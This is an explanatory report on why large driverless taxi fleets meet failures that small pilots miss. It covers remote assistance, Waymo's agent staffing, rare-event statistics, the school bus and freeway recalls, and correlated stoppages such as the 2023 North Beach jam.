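# Why large driverless fleets meet failures that small pilots miss

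## How a driverless fleet gets help when a car is stuck

In a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, the steering, braking and accelerating are done by an automated driving system, which is made up of software and hardware. Companies usually begin with a pilot, a small early deployment of some tens of cars in one area, often with generous human support. They add cars and cities once the pilot runs smoothly. The largest American fleet now has about 4,000 cars, and a fleet that size has problems that a pilot rarely meets. More miles bring more edge cases, which are situations so rare that nobody specifically designed or tested the system for them. One event can disable many cars at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Stopped cars also get in each other's way, and the teams that free them are staffed for an ordinary day.

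### Advice or control

Remote operation covers two different jobs. In remote driving, a distant human steers, brakes and accelerates the car. In remote assistance, the human responds to a request from the car or suggests a path, and the car keeps driving itself. A bad connection matters far more in remote driving, because a driver with a delayed picture reacts to a street that has already changed. In remote assistance, the car can still brake for pedestrians while it waits for a response.

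The fullest public account of which companies let remote staff drive a vehicle, and which only let them advise it, comes from letters that seven American companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who had asked about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, answered that its staff can give information and advice but cannot drive a truck remotely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave much the same answer. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest American robotaxi fleet, did too, except that it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. By February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla's operators may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is moving at 2 mph or less, and can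 then drive it at up to 10 mph.

The line between the two jobs is open to dispute. The safety engineer Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, accepts that Waymo's staff are not full teleoperators but argues that they are remote drivers "in a very real sense". A school bus incident gives him some support. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the seven letters. All seven companies had assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. That may be hard to guarantee, because a car can check a proposed path against what its sensors detect but has much less to check an answer against when it asked for help with something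 it could not resolve itself.

### One stuck car, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car slows and may stop. It then sends a confirmation request to a remote human, who checks its reading of which lane the cones close before it proceeds. Cars also send requests when they aren't stuck, including some when the system could confidently continue and some to check whether the cabin is clean.

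No Waymo agent watches the car before it requests help. The request goes to a free agent in a shared pool who is certified for that kind of task. The automated driving system keeps working while it waits, and Waymo claimed in its letter to Markey that the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Otherwise, the agent looks at live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the situation. The agent may then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

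The car can follow the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it merge again, and it drove on. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", after which the agent returns to the pool.

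Other companies arrange the steps a little differently. A Motional car, for instance, first comes to a safe stop, then sends its own proposed plan with the request, so the agent only has to approve the plan or suggest another.

When remote advice does not get a car moving, company staff, a tow crew or a first responder must remove it in person, which is called manual retrieval. At Waymo, a senior group of agents called the Event Response Team deals with collisions and the police and arranges towing, while a separate Roadside Assistance crew goes out to the car. Waymo asks riders on its help page to stay belted in their seats if a ride stops unexpectedly, and the passenger screen shows the name, picture and position of the specialist who is coming. Remote help reaches the car quickly over a network, but the specialist has to drive there, possibly through the jam the car has caused, and can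 attend to only one car at a time.

### A safe stop in a bad place

While a stuck car waits, it should be in a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state it must reach when it cannot continue its trip. Aurora's trucks, for example, pull off the freeway if nobody responds to a request. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for the people inside, since a stationary car will not run anyone over and the staff have time to think.

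A car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the vehicles behind it, which may include fire engines. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a local police officer at the scene of a shooting in Austin had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for cars stranded beside a shoulder on fast roads. Tesla says it needs limited remote driving to move a car from a "compromising position" without waiting for someone to fetch it. Markey's office raises a reasonable doubt about having cars pull over when they lose contact, since this works only if the car can get off the road without guidance.

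An officer can drive a stuck car away, as one did in Austin, only if it has a steering wheel. Zoox's robotaxis and Tesla's two-seat Cybercab have no wheel or pedals, so nobody can climb in and drive them. An officer can also move only one car at a time, which is too slow when many stop together, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

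On February 17, 2026, the day of its letter to Markey, Waymo published its first detailed staffing figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. This ratio is a rough guide at best, because the 70 include the Event Response Team and some of the cars are always charging or parked. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty.

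About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The Event Response Team works only from the United States. If one of the four centres fails, the others take over its requests, but this arrangement doesn't help with a surge of requests from cars on the street.

Waymo bases its staffing on records of how often its cars request help, by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage. It can bring in more agents when needed, but its plan starts from ordinary demand. Zoox described a more direct safeguard in its letter. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when they are stretched, calls in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

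Waymo also disclosed its latency, the time information takes to travel between car and agent. The median one-way figure is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second from the Philippines probably matters little for advice, since a person needs seconds to read a scene and respond. It would matter more for remote driving. Markey's office cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay was enough to make remote driving dangerous, and a car at 25 mph travels 11 feet in that time.

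Waymo's latency figures leave out the wait for a free agent, which is the more important delay for a stuck car. The "matter of seconds" for the whole exchange is an average, and Markey had asked for the worst case too. An average over millions of miles of mostly quiet driving doesn't show how long a car waits when several hundred cars send requests within the same few minutes.

### What the seven companies kept back

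Markey published his office's report on March 31, 2026. Its most important finding for large fleets is that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles receive help from remote staff. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its system drives, since most requests resolve themselves. May Mobility argued that companies count these sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead.

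These objections have some force for ranking the companies' software, but much less for judging whether a company has enough staff. Waymo's cars drive 340 miles per agent-hour, and two made-up request rates show how much the workload could vary. If a car needed an agent's answer once every 100 miles, each agent would handle three or four requests an hour and have time to spare. If it needed one every 5 miles, each agent would face 68 requests an hour, more than one a minute, and even a modest surge would leave cars waiting. Without the real rate, one agent for every 43 cars could be too few or more than enough.

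Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, so staff need not grow in proportion to mileage. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6 percent. As software gets better at handling common problems, the remaining requests will tend to be more unusual. Neither company gave a request rate.

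The report also found that only Waymo uses agents overseas or has a substantial share of agents without an American driver's licence. Waymo requires these agents to hold a Philippine licence and trains them on American road rules. Network delays varied widely. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200, and Zoox a worst case of 333. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 on the way back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. No federal standard sets an acceptable delay for remote assistance, and the report concludes that each company has in effect set its own. It also raises the possibility that a slow connection or an agent without an American licence caused the school bus incident, but it presents no evidence for either. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency,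 to investigate, and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### From a dozen cars to thousands

Tesla went from a pilot to a large fleet in about a year and a half. It began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and supervised rides, and had more than 1,300 cars by December 2, 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, which cites Robotaxi Tracker, a site that pools crowd-sourced and public data. The Texas vehicle register listed even more in that state alone, with 1,507 Teslas registered for driverless operation on November 17, compared with 1,321 Waymos, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But registration does not mean a car is carrying riders, and 200 of those Teslas were added that day.

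Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 cars in six cities in February to around 4,000 in 15 cities by November, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). If the number of agents on duty had stayed at 70, each would now have 57 cars instead of 43. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

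Waymo's fleet size differs widely between cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates from September of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. One company can thus run a mass fleet in one city and a pilot-sized one in another with the same software. The number of cars in a city is a better guide than the national total to the risk of cars blocking each other.

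Baidu's results for the third quarter of 2026 give the distance driven by Apollo Go, the largest robotaxi service in China, but not its total fleet size. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres that quarter, and the service had reached 30 cities by October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). If each car drove as far in a week as Waymo's did in February, that distance would take roughly 1,200 cars. This is only a guess at the scale, since Baidu's cars may well drive fewer or more hours a day.

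Amazon's Zoox has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026), which doesn't give the fleet's size. A federal exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year (Torres, *Zoox Becomes First Steering-Wheel-Free Robotaxi to Charge for Rides*, 2026), but its actual fleet may be far smaller.

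The four also differ in whether anyone from the company still rides along. Waymo's passenger service runs without a driver, and Zoox robotaxis have no driver controls. Tesla's Austin cars appeared to be running without monitors by August 2026, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, and its Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have had nobody in the driver's seat at any hour since November 11. Tesla has not made clear how many of the 10 million miles it claims were supervised. Baidu reports fully driverless service in Shenzhen and Dubai and says such service is still expanding, which suggests that some of its cars elsewhere carry a safety driver. Motional, a much smaller operator, typically still has a person in the car.

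A monitor on board can recover a stuck car faster than anyone the company could send. If the car stops in the wrong place, the monitor may be able to move it without requesting help, waiting for a free agent or having a specialist drive across town. A supervised pilot can therefore run for months and hardly test the arrangements a driverless fleet depends on.

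## Why rare situations become routine as mileage grows

Even a well-run pilot misses most rare problems because its cars drive too few miles to encounter them. The expected number of events of a given kind is their rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven. In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. At the same pace, a 30-car pilot would drive about 2.08 million miles a year.

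Suppose something goes wrong once every 10 million miles. The fleet should meet it about 21 times a year, and the pilot 0.208 times, or about once in five years. If the events are independent and the rate is steady, the chance of a year without one is e^(−x), where x is the expected number for that year. That chance is e^(−0.208), or 81 percent, for the pilot and about one in a billion for the fleet.

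In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a news report documented a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The agency listed no other case in its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025). But because Waymo's cars were adding about two million miles a week, it judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Within six weeks, the Austin school district alone had documented 19, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the agency to Waymo.

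### What a clean record can prove

When a pilot has gone a year without a certain event, its operator can use the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate could still be. After n miles without an event, the upper limit on the rate is 3/n per mile, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the operator should have expected three events in n miles, and the chance of seeing none would have been e^(−3), or about 5 percent. At any higher rate, the chance would have been smaller.

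The pilot drove 2.08 million miles without an event, which puts the upper limit on the event rate at one per 690,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet 100 times larger would have 300 events a year, or nearly six a week. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but an operator can't tell from the pilot's clean year how many to prepare for.

Under the same rule, a company's cars must drive 30 million miles without an event to show that it happens less than once per 10 million miles. That would take the pilot more than 14 years and the fleet less than eight weeks.

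Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so they calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet would take 16 months at its February pace, and the 30-car pilot would take 132 years.

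This assumes that the miles are alike. If the company changes the software or sends the cars somewhere new partway through, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the later ones.

### A thousand kinds of trouble

The arithmetic so far covers one kind of event, but a city has many. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the number of kinds matters as much as how often each occurs. A distribution of events has a heavy tail when the rare kinds together make up a large share of the total. Fixing the problems found in testing then brings little progress, because each one was unlikely to recur anyway.

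How much a pilot's fixes help a larger fleet depends on how many kinds of event make up the total rate. In one imaginary city, a single fault causes all the trouble and occurs once per 100,000 miles. The pilot meets it about 21 times in its year, and the engineers end the trouble by fixing it. In a second imaginary city, there are 1,000 kinds of event, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The total rate is the same, so the pilot again records about 21 events. But the chance of meeting any particular kind is only about 2 percent, so nearly all of the 21 events are of different kinds. Fixing all of them perfectly would remove about 2 percent of the total rate. A fleet of 3,000 cars with those fixes would still meet about 2,040 events in a year, compared with 2,080 without them.

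The same fleet has an 87.5 percent chance of meeting any given kind within a year. So it would meet about 875 of the 1,000 kinds, including more than 850 that the pilot's engineers had never seen.

No operator knows how many kinds of event there are, but it can still estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of events. In the second city, almost every event in the pilot's log is the only one of its kind, so the estimate is 98 percent. If nobody fixed anything during the year, the fleet's log would hold about 260 kinds that appeared once among 2,080 events, which gives 12.5 percent. Both estimates match the true share of events that come from kinds not yet seen.

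An operator could run this calculation on its own incident log before adding cars. A log made up mostly of one-off incidents is a warning, even if it is short and every incident on it has a fix. One weakness of the estimate is that somebody must decide when two incidents are of the same kind.

The example also understates how much early fixes help. Real events differ in frequency, and a pilot meets the most common ones first, so its early fixes remove much more than 2 percent. Unusual static obstacles, for example, fell from nearly all of Motional's remote interactions to a small share. The difficulty comes after the common problems are fixed, when the company sees few failures in its pilot and concludes that the remaining problems will be just as easy to fix.

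### Fireworks in the road

On July 4, 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over lit fireworks. One was empty and caught fire after running over what the company called a small firework, according to CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco*. Another carried a passenger, Rose Peterson, who filmed it driving through an exploding firework in the middle of an intersection, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo said Peterson's car was undamaged, but she told the New York Times that it smelled as if it were on fire and stalled at the next intersection, according to Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026).

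If two strikes on the Fourth of July are typical for Waymo's San Francisco fleet of about 1,200 cars, a fleet of 30 would average 0.05 strikes each Fourth of July, or one every 20 years. Extra driving in March wouldn't make the pilot much more likely to see one, because exposure depends on how many cars are on the street on nights when people set off fireworks, and a one-year pilot includes very few of those nights. Annual mileage can therefore be a poor measure of experience with anything tied to a season or a holiday.

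Small writes that such edge cases are becoming more common as Waymo's fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars, though he doesn't say how many there have been. He quotes a federal regulator who rejected the label in a July letter: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A single car may go a long time without coming upon a fire or a police cordon, but a large city has them every day, and a company with a thousand cars there should expect to meet them often. A company that calls them edge cases is admitting that it didn't design or test its system for predictable events.

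### The school buses

Encounters with school buses are even more ordinary. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In rare cases, a car stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users are about to do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way while the bus's red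 lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The first known case of the fault occurred on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on November 14, and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but that experience did not prevent a fault introduced by an update.

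The fleet received twelve citations in about seven weeks while driving two million miles a week, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. NHTSA put the fleet at about 2,000 cars in October. At the same rate per car, a 30-car pilot with this faulty software would have received an average of 0.18 citations over the seven weeks. It would have had an 84 percent chance of receiving none, so it would probably have looked fine. This estimate is rough because 30 cars that all worked in Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations, would have been more likely to be cited, and because citations leave out every case that nobody filmed.

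The violations continued after the fix. Five of the 19 in Austin came after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Old software may explain some of these, since the last cars didn't get the fix until November 17, but it can't explain the violations in the new year. By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine, Blad reports.

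The best documented of these happened in Austin at about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from video in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent a confirmation request: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, followed by the car behind it.

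The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey had raised two explanations, a slow connection and the lack of an American driver's licence, but neither is likely to apply to an agent in Michigan. The car had detected enough of the scene to stop and send the right question, which the agent answered incorrectly.

Remote agents also make rare mistakes, and a fleet that drives more miles will encounter more of them. At the invented rate of one answered request per 100 miles, if agents get one answer in 10,000 wrong, the fleet's cars would receive four wrong answers a week and the pilot's would receive one every 25 weeks.

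The October and January failures had different causes, though they look the same from the kerb. In October the prediction software failed, and in January a person misread a screen, so fixing the software does nothing to prevent the second kind of failure. A company that logged both kinds as "passed a school bus" could have believed in November that it had solved the problem.

The NTSB is investigating another Austin case from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Nineteen of Austin's 23 violations up to late January had happened by the end of that November, so the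 agency is presumably counting more incidents than these. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That may mean the later improvements worked, though schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

A large fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles before an official investigation is finished. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. At its February pace, Waymo's fleet would drive 208 to 416 million miles in that time.

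### What a large fleet learns

However, a large fleet also finds and fixes problems sooner, and a software update can improve every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. At the school bus fault's rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles, a 30-car pilot driving 30,000 miles a week would have taken about 40 weeks to get its first. Waymo had the first known case within about a week of deploying the software broadly, and every car had the fix eight weeks after that case.

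Now suppose that engineers in the imaginary city with 1,000 kinds of event fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears. After a year, the fleet's engineers have fixed 875 kinds, and the rate of trouble has fallen to an eighth of its original level. The pilot, with equally good engineers, would need a century to make the same progress.

But the fleet has to encounter those 875 kinds before they can be fixed. That makes about 17 new incidents a week on public streets, compared with 21 in a year for the pilot. Over the year, the fleet averages one incident per 238,000 miles and the pilot one per 100,000. The fleet's rate is less than half the pilot's, but it has 42 times as many incidents. A company reporting its rate and a resident reading the local news could therefore give accurate accounts of the year that seem to contradict each other.

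Assuming that every fix works perfectly is optimistic, as the school bus example shows. An operator can learn from a car's first awkward stop with little harm done, but the first time a car passes children getting on a bus, a child may be hurt. Operators therefore have good reason to look for such cases in simulation or on a test track before they happen in traffic.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, the figure Small quotes. If this is right, 3,000 of its cars have about as many such crashes as 180 human-driven cars covering the same distance per car. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* reports that an earlier version of the comparison, over 127 million miles without a human driver, found 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 percent fewer airbag deployments. Peña told The Robot Report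 that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

These are the company's own figures, but they cover a great many miles, and the gap is so wide that chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of strange incidents can still grow, because the figures count only crashes. The school bus violations in Waymo's recall filing involved no collisions, so they do not affect the crash record, and neither does a car that blocks a street. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that came to a similar view, that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human drivers but also disrupt emergency crews and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

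*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its vehicles also do better than humans around school buses. The claim is plausible. The NTSB describes five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on January 12 as ordinary passenger vehicles. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the filing doesn't give the rates.

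A crash that January can be used to support both sides. A Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a girl who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its own peer-reviewed model. If the model is right, the car did much better than a person would have. NHTSA still opened an investigation, partly to learn how the cars are meant to behave around schools when children are arriving and leaving.

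The record has two other limits. First, deaths are so rare that even 127 million miles are too few to estimate their rate well. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a death would leave an upper limit of about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A large fleet can drive enough miles to close this gap within a few years, but a pilot can't. Second, the record is an average over all the miles driven, most of them in cities where Waymo has many cars, so it reveals little about a bad night in a city where Waymo has thirty cars.

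### New cities, new weather, new roads

Expansion keeps adding new kinds of rare situations, so a fleet keeps meeting surprises even if it learns from each one. With a fixed list of 1,000 kinds, the surprises would eventually run out. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) connects the unexpected situations Waymo's cars keep meeting with the company's spread to 15 cities.

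On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but did not stop it. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and every version of the software since March 2022, and mentions no earlier event. The weakness had apparently been in the cars for four years and well over 100 million miles, most of them driven in places where flooded high-speed roads are unusual.

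On the same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding, while its engineers worked on a lasting fix. This remedy is sensible and quick, but it also prevents the cars from gaining more experience of the situation they handled badly.

Suppose a new city adds 50 kinds of event found only there, each occurring once per 10 million miles driven in the city. In their first year, 30 cars would meet about nine of these kinds, while 500 cars would meet 48. The company's 208 million miles elsewhere would help with everything the cities have in common, but not with these 50. A smooth first summer also gives no evidence of how a service that opened in spring will handle ice.

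A new type of road has the same effect as a new city. In the Phoenix area, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between lane-closure cones on May 18, according to The Washington Times (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which a useful rule overrode a more important one. Such conflicts may be one reason the tail is so long. A system with 100 such rules has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and the two rules in most pairs will rarely apply at the same moment.

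Waymo's trouble on freeways returned between October 1 and November 6, when its cars entered closed lanes at least eight times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on November 6 to reduce the risk, but within days three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, The Straits Times). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It called the recall a standard step "as we scale to more complex driving environments".

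The freeway cases also violate the arithmetic's assumption that events are independent. Twelve of the 13 entries in April and May fell on two days. That would be very unlikely among unconnected drivers, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next one to arrive.

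## Why one event can stop many cars at once

Stoppages can cluster, as the freeway entries did, and on a much larger scale. Two cars fail independently if a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the other more likely. A flat tyre in one part of town doesn't make a dirty sensor in another more likely. In a common-cause failure, one event stops many cars, so a crew that could easily free a hundred cars over a month may have to free them all in one evening.

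A stoppage can also spread from car to car, when one stops in a narrow street and those behind it can't get past. Stoppages then come in clusters, though this isn't strictly a common-cause failure, because each car stops for the one ahead.

### What the cars share

The cars in a driverless fleet share much more than a city's taxi drivers, who share streets and perhaps an app but make their own decisions. The cars run the same software, which is how one faulty release could make Waymo cars in several cities pass school buses. They also use the same maps. Baidu suspended its Apollo Go service in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The cars connect over the same mobile networks to the same company servers and send requests to the same pool of remote agents.

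Cars in one city also face the same street conditions, such as a flood, a festival crowd or a power cut. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, dead traffic lights led many Waymo cars to send confirmation requests at once.

A backup helps only against failures that do not also affect the backup. Suppose a car has two phone connections, and each fails for one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, the car loses both for one hour in a million, or about one hour a century. If one failure in ten hits both connections, the car loses both for about one hour in 10,000, or nearly an hour a year. Reliability engineers call this fraction, here one in ten, the beta factor. Using two phone companies protects a car against one broken mast, but much less against a crowd that overloads every mast in the area.

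### How correlation changes the numbers

Take a fleet of N cars, each with a chance p of being stuck at any given moment. On average, Np cars are stuck. How far the number swings around that average depends on r, the correlation between any two cars, which is 0 if they get stuck independently and 1 if they always get stuck together. Each car adds p(1−p) to the variance, and each of the N(N−1) ways of pairing one car with another adds rp(1−p). The total is:

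Variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

If each of 800 cars has a 1 percent chance of being stuck at any given moment, an average of 8 are stuck at once. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is 2.8. Twenty or more cars would be stuck at about one moment in 4,000, and the chance of 100 or more would be below one in 10^70. If r, the correlation between any two cars' failures, is 0.1, the average is still 8, but the standard deviation is about 25.

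Even a correlation of 0.1 means that if one car is stuck, the chance that any other given car is stuck rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent. With 799 other cars in the fleet, a passenger in a stuck car would find, on average, that 87 others were stuck too, compared with 8 if failures were independent. A company could therefore truthfully report an average of 8 stuck cars while most of its stranded passengers were waiting on nights when far more cars needed help.

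The same correlation would be hard to notice in a 30-car pilot. The average would still be 0.3 stuck cars, and the standard deviation would rise only from about 0.5 to 1.1, so the pilot would occasionally have two or three stuck cars instead of one.

When cars fail independently, the number of failures is proportionally steadier in a larger fleet because ups and downs tend to cancel out. Its standard deviation falls from about 180 percent of the average with 30 cars to 35 percent with 800. But if failures have a correlation of 0.1 between cars, it falls only from about 360 percent to 316, and no number of cars would bring it below 314.

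The standard deviation also doesn't show how often large stoppages happen or how big they are. In one imaginary fleet of 800, about 7 cars are stuck in an ordinary hour, but all 800 stop in one hour out of 1,000. In another, about one car is stuck in an ordinary hour, but 100 stop in 7 percent of hours. Both fleets have an average of 8 stuck cars and a correlation of about 0.1. An operator who prepared for three standard deviations above the average, or about 84 cars, would have too few staff for the large stoppages in both fleets, and far too few in the first. It is more useful to ask which single events could stop many cars, and how many each would stop.

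### Why mileage does not reveal these events

A fleet that drives more miles encounters more school buses, but not more city-wide events such as power cuts. The number of those it meets depends on how many years the company operates and in how many cities. If a city has such an event once every five years on average, a one-year pilot there has an 18 percent chance of meeting one (1 − e^(−0.2)), whether it runs 30 cars or 3,000.

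If such an event happens about once every five years in each city, a company in 15 cities would see about three a year on average. If the events are independent, it would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one in a given year. By the rule of three, a company in one city would need 15 years without an event to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one every five years. Fifteen cities could provide the same evidence in one year if they face similar risks and the company doesn't change its system much during that year.

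The same event stops more cars in a larger fleet. If it stopped one car in eight, a 30-car pilot would have about four stuck cars and a fleet of 800 would have 100. Even if the event occurs during a pilot, the operator may learn little from it, because a small crew can fetch four cars in an evening and record a minor nuisance. The share of cars that stopped would be a better warning than the number.

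Some faults in the company's own system depend on how often the company changes it, not on how far the cars drive. If a company changes its software or server settings once a week, and one change in 250 causes a fleet-wide fault, it will have such a fault about every five years. Other faults come sooner with more cars, since servers that can handle 30 cars may fail under the load of 800. If all 15 cities depend on the same servers, their failures are no longer independent. The company may then have fewer events, but a single one could stop cars in every city.

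### North Beach, August 2023

On August 10, 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours, with no cap on fleet size. The next night, as many as ten Cruise cars stopped and blocked Grant Avenue in the North Beach neighbourhood, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023).

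More driverless cars stalled several miles away, near the Outside Lands music festival in Golden Gate Park, Fortune reported that month. A police officer drove one Cruise car out of the way but couldn't take control of the others, and the street had to close.

Cruise first blamed "wireless connectivity issues". It said the festival, about four miles from North Beach, had strained the phone network and delayed connections to its cars. The police also said the crowd had overloaded the network. Aaron Peskin, the city supervisor for North Beach, exchanged text messages with a Cruise manager about the company's difficulty rerouting the cars remotely. He said Cruise was considering its own phone network for San Francisco.

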